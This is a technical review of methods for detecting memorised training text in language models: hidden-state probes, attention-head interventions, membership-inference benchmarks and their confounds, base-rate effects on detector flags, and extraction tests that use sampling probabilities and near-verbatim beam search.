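Most of the passages are openings of standard texts, such as the MIT and GPL licences and "Lorem ipsum". Each has a control in a similar style that the model doesn't know well. For the MIT licence, which begins "Permission is hereby granted", the control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". The researchers placed 24 neutral introductions in front of every passage and recorded the last token's hidden state at each layer.

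Even two paraphrases differ in ways that a probe might pick up, so Rupa and Andy wrote a second control for each passage and repeated the whole procedure with the first set of controls in place of the memorised passages. The gap at layer $d$ is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$g_d = \text{accuracy}_{\text{memorised vs control}}(d) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control vs second control}}(d)$$

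At the last layer of Pythia-70M, for example, the probe correctly classified 99.2% of held-out examples in the main test and 45.5% in the comparison between controls, a gap of 53.7 percentage points.

| Model | Memorised passages | Average gap over layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.347 | 0.537 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | 0.191 | 0.449 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.297 | 0.471 |

With a fixed set of seven passages, the average gap was between 0.27 and 0.34 in four Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1 billion weights, so it did not depend much on model size.

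An untrained network has memorised nothing, so its gap should be zero if the measure responds only to memorisation. Rupa and Andy ran the seven passages through a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights and found an average gap of 0.188, against 0.323 for the trained model, so nearly three fifths of the trained model's average gap doesn't depend on training. Random layers still pass on information about which tokens are present, so a probe can probably use vocabulary that licences have in common.

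The two networks differ more clearly in where the gap appears. In the untrained network, the gap was largest at the first layer (0.327) and had vanished by the last (−0.042). In the trained network, it peaked at the fourth layer (0.643) and was still 0.241 at the last. The evidence therefore comes from the later layers, but the numbers are unstable with only seven passages. Adding an eighth, the standard first line of a Python script, changed the last-layer gap from 0.241 to 0.537.

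A larger test avoids some of these problems. The researchers sampled 4,000 documents from the Pile and took the 30 on which Pythia-70M predicted the largest share of tokens correctly (98% on average). They drew controls from the documents it predicted worst in the same parts of the corpus. The gap peaked at 0.413 and was positive for all 30 documents. Sampling from the Pile confirms that the documents were in the training data, and using 30 of them makes the result much less dependent on any one passage. The subject matter is still narrow, since 28 of the 30 are from GitHub.

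None of these tests rules out the possibility that the probe detects predictability rather than memorisation. For Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy selected the original memorised passages for perplexity below 7.4 and the controls for perplexity above 20. Their second set of controls is also unpredictable. Subtracting one accuracy from the other removes differences between paraphrases but leaves the difference between text the model predicts well and text it predicts poorly. A hidden state that merely represents the model's confidence in the next token could produce the same gap.

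Adding counting sequences and filled-in templates would test this, as Slonski's controls partly did. The study's own closest check used 12 memorised and control continuations that shared a beginning and had similar tokens. Accuracy on held-out examples dropped to 59–73%, which leaves some signal, but much less than the main results suggest.

### Removing the signal

Even a reliable signal need not be what produces the recitation. To find out, Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the hidden states at the fourth layer of Pythia-70M:

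$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

$\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector $w$ rescaled to length 1. The formula sets the hidden state's component along $\hat{w}$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the passages. The average log-probability of a token in the memorised passages fell by 0.053 to 0.116, depending on the passage. Even the larger drop lowers a token's probability by only about 11%, which is rarely enough to change which token is most likely.

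Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction that reveals memorised text is separable from the mechanism that recites it. Their result supports this for one direction at one layer. It is weaker evidence about the signal as a whole, because later layers partly rebuilt the signal, and the average gap across the network fell only from 0.323 to 0.193. Recitation might still depend on the rebuilt part. The edit also lowered the log-probability per token of memorised passages two to five times as much as that of other text, so the direction may have some connection with recall.

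Slonski reached a different result by intervening more heavily. He subtracted an amount along his probe's direction that grew with the square of the hidden state's component in that direction, and used an automated search to set the strength of the change for different layers and types of activation. He reports that this disabled memorisation and left other abilities intact. However, he set up the search to find settings that raised the loss on memorised text to the level of other text while leaving the loss on other text unchanged. Its success shows that changes along these directions can stop recitation, but doesn't show that the directions normally cause it. Running the same search on random directions would help settle the question.

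The internal signal of memorisation can also remain after a model stops reciting the text. Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer network with about 810,000 weights to recite nine short secrets, then edited its weights using a published method. The lowest probability it gave any secret fell from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, although this figure doesn't show how far the other secrets were suppressed. A leave-one-out probe still classified the passages perfectly. In another test, they trained the network to imitate one that had never memorised the secrets. The lowest probability fell even further, but the probe was still 92% accurate, compared with 66% on the network that had never memorised them.

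A probe could therefore flag a text that the model no longer completes. The probe alone can't show whether the text is still in the weights and recoverable with a different prompt, or whether the probe is detecting a trace of earlier training that has no effect on the output.

### Heads, triggers and noise

Instead of starting from a probe, a researcher can start from the recitation and look for the parts of the model that it needs. One technique, causal tracing, compares three runs. A correct prompt produces the memorised text with probability $P_{\text{clean}}$, and an altered prompt produces it with a lower probability, $P_{\text{corrupt}}$. The third run uses the altered prompt but copies in the output of one attention head from the first run, giving $P_{\text{patch}}$. The head's effect is

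$$\frac{P_{\text{patch}} - P_{\text{corrupt}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

which is 1 if that head alone restores the recitation and 0 if it makes no difference.

When Rupa and Andy traced a single secret in a small network, one head out of 32 had an effect of 1. The results were less clear in eight new networks, each trained on one secret, where between 1 and 17 heads were selected for editing. Editing those heads suppressed the secret in only four of the eight networks, and each of those four had at least nine selected heads. Finding one important head therefore doesn't show that a model stores a passage there.

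Stoehr and colleagues (2024) studied the pretrained model GPT-Neo 125M and identified a "memorization head" in its lower layers whose activity is closely associated with memorised paragraphs. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of that study's passages were code, and suspect that the head mostly handles guessed text. In their own analysis of Pythia 12B, the attention patterns that marked guessed passages were strongest at layer 6 of 36, while those that marked recalled passages were strongest at the final layer, between nearby tokens. They cite Menta and colleagues (2025), who reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers while preserving general performance.

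This would explain why some studies locate memorisation near the bottom of a model and others near the top. However, Dentan and colleagues inferred the layer numbers from the parts of the attention tables that the CNNs relied on. They did not alter those parts to see whether the model stopped reciting.

Starting a recitation may also involve different components from continuing it. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lasy and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this by disrupting the input to GPT-Neo 125M and checking whether it could still produce memorised sequences. As Dentan and colleagues describe it, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* similarly reports that certain tokens in the prompt act as triggers. The hidden states of these tokens already encode some later tokens, and the model fills in the rest with its general language abilities. If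 these findings hold, a probe trained on tokens from the middle of a recitation might not recognise a stored passage that the prompt has failed to trigger.

Chen and colleagues carried out the broadest set of interventions, on 20 models from six families. They added random noise to the first layer's output, at 10% to 50% of the output's typical size, and compared the attention heads with those in an undisturbed run. The noise disrupted the early layers, but later layers partly recovered. This recovery was weaker for memorised sequences in every family. The noise impaired recitation most in StarCoder.

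If a basin pulled a recited passage back onto its path, we would expect the opposite result. This finding therefore counts against that idea, at least for disturbances that begin at the first layer. Genre may be a confounder here too, because much of the memorised text is code, where a wrong symbol may matter more than in prose.

The same researchers also disabled attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with the average of the others in its layer, and ranked the heads by how much the recitation changed. To compare two kinds of text, they took the top 20% of heads for each and divided the number of heads in both lists by the number in at least one. Two random lists would score about 11%, since they would share 4% of all heads and together cover 36%.

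In OLMo 3 32B, the lists of important heads for passages from the same domain overlapped by 97% on average, while lists for different domains overlapped by 22%. About 1.4% of its heads were important in every domain, whereas Pythia 12B and StarCoder 7B had no such heads. Chen and colleagues suggest that heads important across domains may serve memorisation itself. The experiment can't establish this without also ranking heads for ordinary text, because these heads may be needed to generate any text.

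The distribution of important heads across layers was similar within a model family but differed between families, so a detector that relies on particular heads or layers would probably need retraining for each family.

### Does a signature carry over to other models?

One detector appears to contradict that expectation. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise texts used to fine-tune a model. Researchers choose the texts for fine-tuning, so they can produce as many correctly labelled examples as they want. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned 10 models on three collections of text and trained the classifier on all 30 combinations. All 10 models were transformers, which use attention heads.

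On seven other transformers and four new collections, the classifier had an average AUC of 0.908. Without retraining, it also worked on models with three other architectures: Mamba (0.963), RWKV (0.972) and RecurrentGemma (0.936). At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 37.5% of the transformers' fine-tuning texts. Ilić and colleagues conclude that memorisation leaves the same signature regardless of architecture.

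Rupa and Andy's probe did not carry over even to other memorised text in the same model. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a secret string until it predicted the string almost perfectly, then applied the probe they had trained on texts memorised during pretraining, the main stage of training. The probe could not distinguish the secret from its control at any layer. Its accuracy was 50% at every layer except the first after the embeddings, where it was 52.1%. When they fine-tuned the model on five secrets and ran the leave-one-out test on those alone, accuracy was 51.4%. The secrets apparently had no common feature that a linear probe could detect.

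Much of the conflict arises because the detectors use different inputs. Ilić and colleagues' classifier compares the probabilities that a model gives to each token before and after fine-tuning, and doesn't use hidden states. Its performance fell most when the features comparing the two versions were removed. Training on a text raises its probability in any of these architectures, and a probability means the same thing in all of them. The leave-one-out probe tests for a shared direction among the hidden states of a single model, with no earlier version for comparison. Training can make a text far more probable without moving its hidden states in the same direction as those of other memorised texts.

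This explanation fits the drop in the classifier's AUC to 0.781 on Wikipedia articles that Llama 2 7B had probably already seen in pretraining, because fine-tuning had less left to change. The classifier detects the effect of recent training, and the model may be unable to recite most of the texts that the classifier flags.

The amount and variety of training data could explain some of the remaining difference. When Ilić and colleagues trained the classifier on 18,000 examples from a single combination of model and text, its AUC was 0.998 on that combination but 0.796 elsewhere. Spreading the same number of examples over all 30 combinations raised the lower figure to 0.860. Rupa and Andy trained their probe on only a handful of passages, mostly licences, so it could easily have relied on features peculiar to those passages.

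The model may also represent the two kinds of memorised text differently. Pythia was trained on the licences repeatedly over a long period, mixed with other text, but learned the secrets in a short burst of fine-tuning. Rupa and Andy suggest that fast fine-tuning in such a small model doesn't build a shared structure.

This may not hold for larger models. In Tulu 2 7B, Dai and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states of texts used for fine-tuning and held-out texts, and recalculated it on random resamples of the texts. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. Chance differences alone would give about 0.5, because resampling adds roughly as much noise as the original sample contained. Training with the reconstruction reward gave 0.44 to 0.54, no better than chance. Ordinary fine-tuning of a larger model on many texts can therefore leave a shared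 direction, but pushing hidden states along it improved membership detection only slightly, to an AUC of 0.60.

Another, simpler possibility is that the leave-one-out probe, which reads the hidden state at the last token, responds to the model's certainty about the next token. A licence opening has a well-known next word, so the model is certain at its last token. Nothing in particular follows a secret, so the model may be uncertain at the end of one even though it predicted the secret perfectly. The probe would then flag the licence and miss the secret. Recording the hidden state halfway through each secret would test this.

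Applying Ilić and colleagues' classifier to the same secrets in Pythia-70M would give a direct comparison. It should detect them easily, since fine-tuning changed their probability so much. Ilić and colleagues have not tested the classifier on pretraining text, where it is harder to use because it needs a version of the model from before training on that text. Pythia's saved checkpoints could supply one, but each text would account for much less of the change between checkpoints than it does in fine-tuning.

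## Why a flagged passage may not be memorised

Researchers usually test a detector on roughly equal numbers of memorised and non-memorised passages. But memorised passages are rare in ordinary text, so a detector that looks accurate in a balanced test can be wrong about nearly everything it flags in ordinary text.

### Base rates

Suppose someone runs a detector over 1,000,000 passages, of which the model has memorised 1,000. The detector catches 20% of the memorised passages and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 200 memorised passages and 9,990 others, so only about 2% of its flags are right. In a balanced test with 1,000 passages of each kind, the same detector would flag 200 memorised passages and 10 others, and about 95% of its flags would be right.

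In general, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of passages that the model has memorised, $t$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the false positive rate. When $\pi$ is small, the result depends mainly on the ratio of $t$ to $f$. A stricter threshold might catch only 5% of the memorised passages at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It would flag 50 memorised passages and about 100 others, so a third of its flags would be right.

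A flag's reliability also varies between models, because some memorise more of their training data than others. OLMo 2 32B completed 0.74% of Wikipedia passages from its training data. At that base rate, 13% of the first detector's flags would be right. StarCoder completed nearly 10% of its training sequences, and at that rate about two thirds of the flags would be right.

### What AUC hides

AUC is the area under a curve that plots $t$ against $f$ for every possible threshold. False positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the plot's width, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. Most of the area comes from thresholds that nobody searching a large corpus would choose. At a false positive rate of 30%, for example, the detector would flag almost 300,000 passages that the model had not memorised.

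Makhija and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.85 for memTrace, but two detectors with that AUC can perform very differently. For example, a set of one million passages might include 1,000 memorised ones. One detector identifies 70% of the memorised passages with certainty and scores all other passages at random, so it can flag 700 memorised passages with no false positives. Another identifies 70% of the non-memorised passages with certainty but can't distinguish the remaining 30% from memorised ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 33 memorised passages and 9,990 non-memorised ones. If a detector's scores for the two groups form bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.85 means it flags about 20% of the memorised passages at the same false positive rate.

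Research on membership inference has moved towards reporting the share of positives caught at a low false positive rate, as Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) describe in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Research on memorisation needs the same figure, but measuring it takes many control passages. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is no higher than 0.01% requires a test on about 30,000 non-memorised passages with none flagged, far more than the 1,000 per subject in MIMIR.

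### Other causes of the same signal

Some kinds of text produce more false positives than others. Potts (2026) points out in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* that many strings a model has not memorised are as probable as those it has. Several kinds of unmemorised text therefore trigger the same detectors.

A counting sequence is the clearest example of text that can be flagged without being memorised. Any detector that responds to the model's certainty will flag it, and one that relies on loss curvature might too.

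Templates and boilerplate are harder to judge because the model has often memorised the fixed wording. If a source file starts with a common licence, a flag on that file may be correct about the licence but give no information about the code below it. The filled-in templates that Slonski's probe flagged also mix fixed wording with text that varies.

A model can copy repeated text from earlier in a passage even if no user has pasted the text in, because a detector usually runs the model on the whole passage in one go. For example, the model may predict the first chorus of an unfamiliar song poorly and the next one almost perfectly. An average over the passage then looks like partial memorisation.

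A model can also rebuild text from general knowledge. Potts compares this to learning a song in a language the singer speaks, where rhyme, grammar and sense determine so much of the wording that the singer may need to memorise only a few key words. He argues that language models do this well enough to produce "memorization illusions", in which a string looks memorised but follows from other things the model has learned.

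None of these explanations fits a paragraph from the middle of a novel well. However, even if the whole passage was never in the corpus, pieces of it may have been. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured what percentage of the seven-word sequences in passages from the Pile's test set also occurred in its training set. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for PubMed Central and 76.9% for GitHub. A model may recognise those pieces even though the passage counts as unseen.

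### Benchmarks that a classifier can solve without the model

Many detectors are also trained or tested on benchmarks in which the training passages differ from the others in date or topic. These benchmarks usually take training passages from before a model's cutoff date and non-training passages from after it. WikiMIA takes its training passages from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the others from pages about events after the start of 2023. A classifier can separate the two groups by the dates of the events.

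Das and colleagues tested this with blind baselines, or text-only classifiers. Their simplest one looked for dates in each WikiMIA passage and labelled the passage as training data if the latest date was before 2023. It caught 52.3% of the training passages at a false positive rate of 5%, more than the best published method that used a model. A classifier that only counted words did better still. The researchers found the same problem in all eight datasets they examined, including these:

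| Benchmark | Measure | Best published method using a model | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | Caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers from adjacent months | Caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

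Matching the two groups of texts on obvious properties did not remove other differences between them. The Gutenberg benchmark restricted both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the website had changed its standard preface between the two collections, and links that once ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". The arXiv benchmark compared papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, but the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term associated with a conference deadline that month.

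These results mean that a high score on such a benchmark is no evidence that a method has detected training text, since a classifier can get the same score without using the language model. They do not prove that the published methods respond only to dates and formatting.

### Random splits and their limits

One remedy is to split a collection at random before training and hold part of it back, as was done for the Pile's test set. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a word-count classifier on passages from both sides of that split, and its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55 on all seven subjects. Duan and colleagues applied existing membership methods to Pythia, and these also did little better than chance, with AUCs below 0.6 on every subject but GitHub.

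That result is less discouraging for detecting memorisation than for detecting membership, because even a perfect detector of recited text would score close to 0.5 on such a split. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership tests work when they combine evidence from many documents. Such tests could help a publisher find out whether a developer trained on its archive, but they don't help to flag a single passage.

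The two sides of a random split share a lot of text. MIMIR, which Duan and colleagues built from the Pile, therefore comes in versions that leave out non-training passages that overlap too much with the training text. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) treats these versions as levels of difficulty, with higher overlap making the task harder. But removing the overlapping passages makes the remaining ones unusual. On the strictest version, Meeus and colleagues used word counts to separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.86 for GitHub and 0.78 for PubMed Central. Duan and colleagues warn that the filtering makes the two groups differ and do not recommend it for benchmarks.

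WikiMIA-24 has a later cutoff date than WikiMIA but collects passages in the same way, so it probably has the same flaw, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). Das and colleagues recommend the models released with DataComp-LM, whose developers drew the training pools at random from a collection of 240 trillion tokens. The developers then filtered the pools, so researchers have to apply the same filter to the held-out text.

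### Hidden-state and attention detectors

Most of the memTrace results came from the MIMIR version that allows up to 80% overlap. A word-count classifier scores close to chance there, except on GitHub, where its AUC is 0.68 and memTrace's ranges from 0.67 to 0.78. On WikiMIA, memTrace's AUC of 0.79 to 0.94 is lower than the word-count classifier's, which is about 0.99. The memTrace scores on MIMIR's Wikipedia, PubMed Central and Hacker News passages look like better evidence, because vocabulary can't explain them.

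Word counts are a weak baseline, though. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a stronger control for models of tabular data. Auditors keep the same examples and labels but replace the model with a "blind" one trained on entirely different data. Any accuracy that remains must come from the examples, so auditors count only the extra accuracy they get with the original model as evidence that it was trained on them.

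Makhija and colleagues' results include something close to this control. MIMIR's labels follow the Pile's split, which determined what Pythia and GPT-Neo trained on, but Meta assembled the data for LLaMA 7B separately. The labels should therefore be almost irrelevant to LLaMA, and a membership detector should score about 0.5 on it. On LLaMA, memTrace scored 0.90 for Wikipedia, 0.85 for Hacker News and 0.78 for GitHub, each the highest score among the seven models. Unless LLaMA's training data happened to follow the same split, the classifier was responding to something other than membership. The cause could be a difference between the two sets of passages or a side effect of the processing, such as the padding that makes passages in a batch equally long. Either would also undermine the Pythia results.

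*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses only attention weights. Some of its features compare each attention head's weights with the corresponding weights one layer up. Others record how the weights change when the researchers delete tokens, replace them or put unrelated text in front. The researchers then train a small neural network on these features to separate training passages from others.

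On 32-token excerpts from WikiMIA, AttenMIA's AUC was between 0.976 and 0.997, depending on the model and the features, while Meeus and colleagues reached 0.988 using word counts. On 128-token excerpts, the AUC for word counts rose to 0.994, while AttenMIA's fell to between 0.866 and 0.975. Zaree and colleagues attribute the fall to longer passages obscuring the signs of memorisation. The results at either length do not show that attention reveals more about these passages than their vocabulary does.

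The MIMIR results have a similar problem. The researchers don't specify which version they used when describing the datasets, but their figures for plain perplexity give a clue. The AUCs in the table are for Pythia 1.4B, except those for word counts, which use no model. The random-split figures come from a copy of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, but this makes little difference here.

| Subject | Perplexity, random split (Duan) | Perplexity (Zaree) | Word counts, strictest overlap filter (Meeus) | AttenMIA |
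|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile web pages | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| arXiv | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| PubMed Central | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GitHub | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Perplexity does far better in Zaree and colleagues' experiments than on the random split, which suggests that they used a version of the dataset with an overlap filter. AttenMIA also does best on the same subjects as word counts. It beats word counts throughout, and some of that margin may come from the model having trained on the text. Running AttenMIA on a model that never trained on the Pile would show how much.

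Zaree and colleagues also used AttenMIA to rank text that GPT-2 generated from short web prompts. They measured how similar each output was to the source page's own continuation. The correlation between AttenMIA's score and this similarity was 0.48, against 0.32 for the best older measure. However, they used only the 1,000 most similar and 1,000 least similar of 14,000 outputs, and leaving out the middle of a range usually inflates a correlation. The two high-scoring examples they print are an alphabetical list of countries and the standard footer of the website host Wikidot. GPT-2 may well have memorised both, but they are also typical of the text that produces false positives.

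### Choosing the layer, feature and threshold

A researcher who reports only the best layer may be reporting a chance effect, and the risk is greater when choosing the best of hundreds of attention heads. Suppose 400 heads carry no information about memorisation, and a researcher scores each on 100 memorised and 100 control passages. A single head's AUC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.04, but if the heads vary independently, the best of the 400 would have an AUC of about 0.62.

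One comparison in *AttenMIA* has this weakness. The paper measures how well scores separate training from non-training passages on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports 0.70 for the best attention head. The older methods, which reached 0.51 to 0.56, each produced only one score. A flexible search also makes the theory behind a detector hard to test. In one place, the paper reports that attention shifts more for training passages when the researchers delete tokens. Elsewhere, it describes attention on training passages as more stable under such changes. A classifier can succeed in either case because it learns from the labels which group's attention shifts more.

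Both AttenMIA and memTrace use cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the classifier on most of the passages and tests it on the rest. This prevents the classifier from learning the test passages. It gives no protection if the researchers chose the design using the same scores, as Zaree and colleagues did when they decided which layers and perturbations to combine. It also can't reveal a difference in date or topic between the two groups of passages, because the same difference appears in every part of the data.

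Thresholds also need separate data. A researcher who tests on a fifth of MIMIR's 1,000 non-training passages has 200 passages, so a threshold with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags two of them. With only two false positives, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. At 3.6%, the detector in the first example would raise about 36,000 false flags instead of 9,990.

### What a control set needs

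A sound test uses one group of passages to choose the layer and features, another to set the threshold, and a third that the researchers score only once. No document or author should appear in more than one group. When Das and colleagues split BookMIA by author, the AUC of their blind baseline fell from 0.914 to 0.803.

The positive examples should be passages that the model has been shown to recite. The control texts suggested for trajectory curvature are a start, but a full set has to rule out more explanations:

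| Controls should include or match | Explanation this tests |
|---|---|
| The same sources, dates and formatting | The detector recognises a period or a website |
| The same lengths and positions in the context | The features depend on length |
| Similar overlap with the training data | The controls are unusual text |
| Counting sequences, filled-in templates and self-repeating text with equally low perplexity | The detector responds to certainty |
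| Training passages that the model can't complete | The detector responds to membership |

Duan and colleagues suggest measuring how many word sequences the controls share with the training corpus, then comparing that overlap with the overlap for a sample held out from the corpus. Wikipedia articles from after August 2023 had an average overlap of only 13.9% with the Pile, well below that of the Pile's own test set, so they make poor controls for a model trained on the Pile.

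Matching can fail in unexpected ways, so the researchers should also run a blind baseline on the final set and repeat the test with a blind model. Meeus and colleagues recommend avoiding matching altogether by inserting random, unique sequences into the training data and holding back others generated in the same way. Chance alone then decides which sequences the model is trained on. However, random sequences don't resemble the text that models usually memorise.

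### When a weak flag is still useful

A detector can save a lot of work even if 98% of its flags are wrong. In the first example, the detector flags 10,190 of 1,000,000 passages, and 200 of the flagged passages are memorised. Checking 10,190 passages chosen at random would find about 10 memorised ones. At one minute per check, the flagged passages would take about a week of non-stop work, compared with nearly two years for the full million.

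How much time the detector saves depends on how long each check takes. If a check is as quick as the detector, it is better to check everything. If it is very slow, the stricter threshold is better, because it requires about three checks for each memorised passage found, compared with 51 at the looser one. But the stricter threshold misses 950 of the 1,000 memorised passages and the looser one misses 800, so a missing flag is not evidence that a passage is safe.

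Adding a second check also removes fewer errors than the separate false positive rates suggest. Cooper and colleagues' 50-token completion test had a false positive rate of 0.04%, which would leave only about four of the 9,990 false flags if its errors were independent of the detector's. But a counting sequence sets off the detector and passes the completion test for the same reason, so the number left could be much larger.

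## Testing whether the model completes the passage

The most direct way to check a flagged passage is to give the model the beginning and see whether it produces the rest. The result is not conclusive, because a model can complete text it never stored and fail to complete text it has stored.

### Running the test

The basic test is discoverable extraction, usually with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. Checking a flagged passage takes some further steps:

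1. **Choose the split.** If the suffix also occurs in the prefix, the model can simply copy it, so the tester has to split the passage elsewhere.
2. **Set a tolerance.** The tester decides in advance whether the output must match the suffix exactly or how far it may differ.
3. **Move the starting point.** The tester repeats the test from other places in the same document.
4. **Change the prefix.** The tester lengthens, shortens or rewords it.

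The test suits base models, which continue whatever text they receive. A chatbot may reply to the prefix instead.

Outsiders need to test a document from several starting points because they rarely know how the developer divided it into training sequences. In a study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues moved a 100-token window through each book 10 characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*.

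The same study varied the prefix from 25 to 800 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B completed more of the books it had trained on when given longer prefixes, but the gains levelled off. In *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, there were some long stretches that the model did not complete at any prefix length. A success is more striking when the prefix is short, because the model has less text to work from.

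A tester who rewords the prompt enough times may find one that makes the model produce almost any text, whether or not the model memorised it. One published method counts a text as memorised if a computer search can find a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version of this method on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt that produced a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt that produced a 23-token remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. This prompt contained several words from the remark. The method's success on Gretzky's line therefore doesn't show that the model memorised it, though it may well have.

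### From a yes or no to a probability

The probability of the whole suffix, $p_z$, gives the tester more information than a yes or no. The tester can calculate it without generating any text, by running the model once over the prefix and suffix together and multiplying the probabilities of each suffix token.

If the model samples its output, the chance that the suffix appears at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p_z)^n$. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a toolkit for privacy audits, uses this pair of numbers, attempts and probability, to express the risk. To reach a chance $c$ of seeing the suffix, the tester needs

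$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p_z)}$$

attempts, rounded up. Small differences per token make an enormous difference over 50 tokens:

| Probability of every token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Samples for a 90% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 29 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 446 |
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | about 161,000 |

A greedy decoding test doesn't show how likely a model is to produce a suffix when sampling. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, compares a suffix with a probability of 0.5 to one with a probability of 0.002. Both might pass a greedy test, but the first should appear about once in 2 samples and the second about once in 500.

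Greedy decoding can also misrepresent how likely a model is to output a suffix. Suppose a model gives every token in the suffix a probability of 100%, except for one that gets 49% while a rival gets 51%. Greedy decoding never produces the suffix, although sampling would produce it about half the time. If instead every token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of only 40% but every rival has less, greedy decoding produces the suffix, while sampling would produce it about once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

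Most of the published probabilities assume top-*k* sampling with $k=40$. At each step the model samples only from its 40 most probable tokens, whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A suffix containing a token outside the top 40 therefore has a probability of zero. In their book study, Cooper and colleagues count a suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, or a geometric mean of about 87% per token.

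When a claim depends on the model actually producing the text, it helps to generate the output as well as calculate its probability. The two calculations use slightly different arithmetic, and a tiny numerical difference can change which token ranks first. Cooper and colleagues ran the prompt-search software 16 times, and in 11 of those runs it reported successes that failed when the model generated the text. The search stops as soon as the target tokens rank first, so its prompts often succeed by a very small margin.

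### Counting near-copies

An exact match is a strict requirement. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B continues a sentence about Tom and Daisy, its most probable output matches the book except that it ends with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. That version has a probability of 14.8%, the exact text has 14.3%, and a third version with two small edits has 6.7%. The standard test counts this as a failure, even though the model has about a one in seven chance of producing the exact text and more than a one in three chance of producing one of the three versions.

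The usual measure of closeness is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The near-verbatim probability is then the total probability of every continuation within a chosen distance of the suffix:

$$p_{z,\varepsilon} = \sum_{v\,:\,\mathrm{dist}(v,z)\le\varepsilon} \Pr(v \mid \text{prefix})$$

Adding up every term is impossible in practice because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Sampling is possible but slow. If the true probability is 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one near-copy, and a reliable estimate of a 0.1% probability takes around 100,000 samples.

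Decoding-constrained beam search avoids most of this work by following only the likeliest continuations:

1. The search keeps up to 20 partial continuations at a time.
2. It extends each one with its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates.
3. It keeps the 20 most probable candidates and repeats the process.
4. At the last token it keeps all 800, and the tester adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the suffix.

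The sum can't exceed the true near-verbatim probability, because each continuation is different and the search computes its exact probability. It can be lower, since the search may have dropped other near-copies. For one *Gatsby* passage in Llama 2 7B, the sum reached 89% of an estimate based on 10,000 samples per run, using about as much compute as 20 samples.

With this method, Cooper and colleagues counted 2.57% of Wikipedia sequences as extractable from OLMo 2 32B, compared with 1.42% when they used the probability of the exact suffix. For some sequences, the near-verbatim probability was above 85% even though the exact suffix had a probability of zero. This could happen if the test copy contains an odd character or misprint that the model leaves out.

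Allowing near-copies also makes it easier for unmemorised text to pass. With a tolerance of five tokens, the model's completion of a filled-in template might pass despite a wrong name and date, which may be the only parts the model would have needed to memorise. Any comparison text therefore needs to be tested with the same tolerance.

### A baseline from text the model never saw

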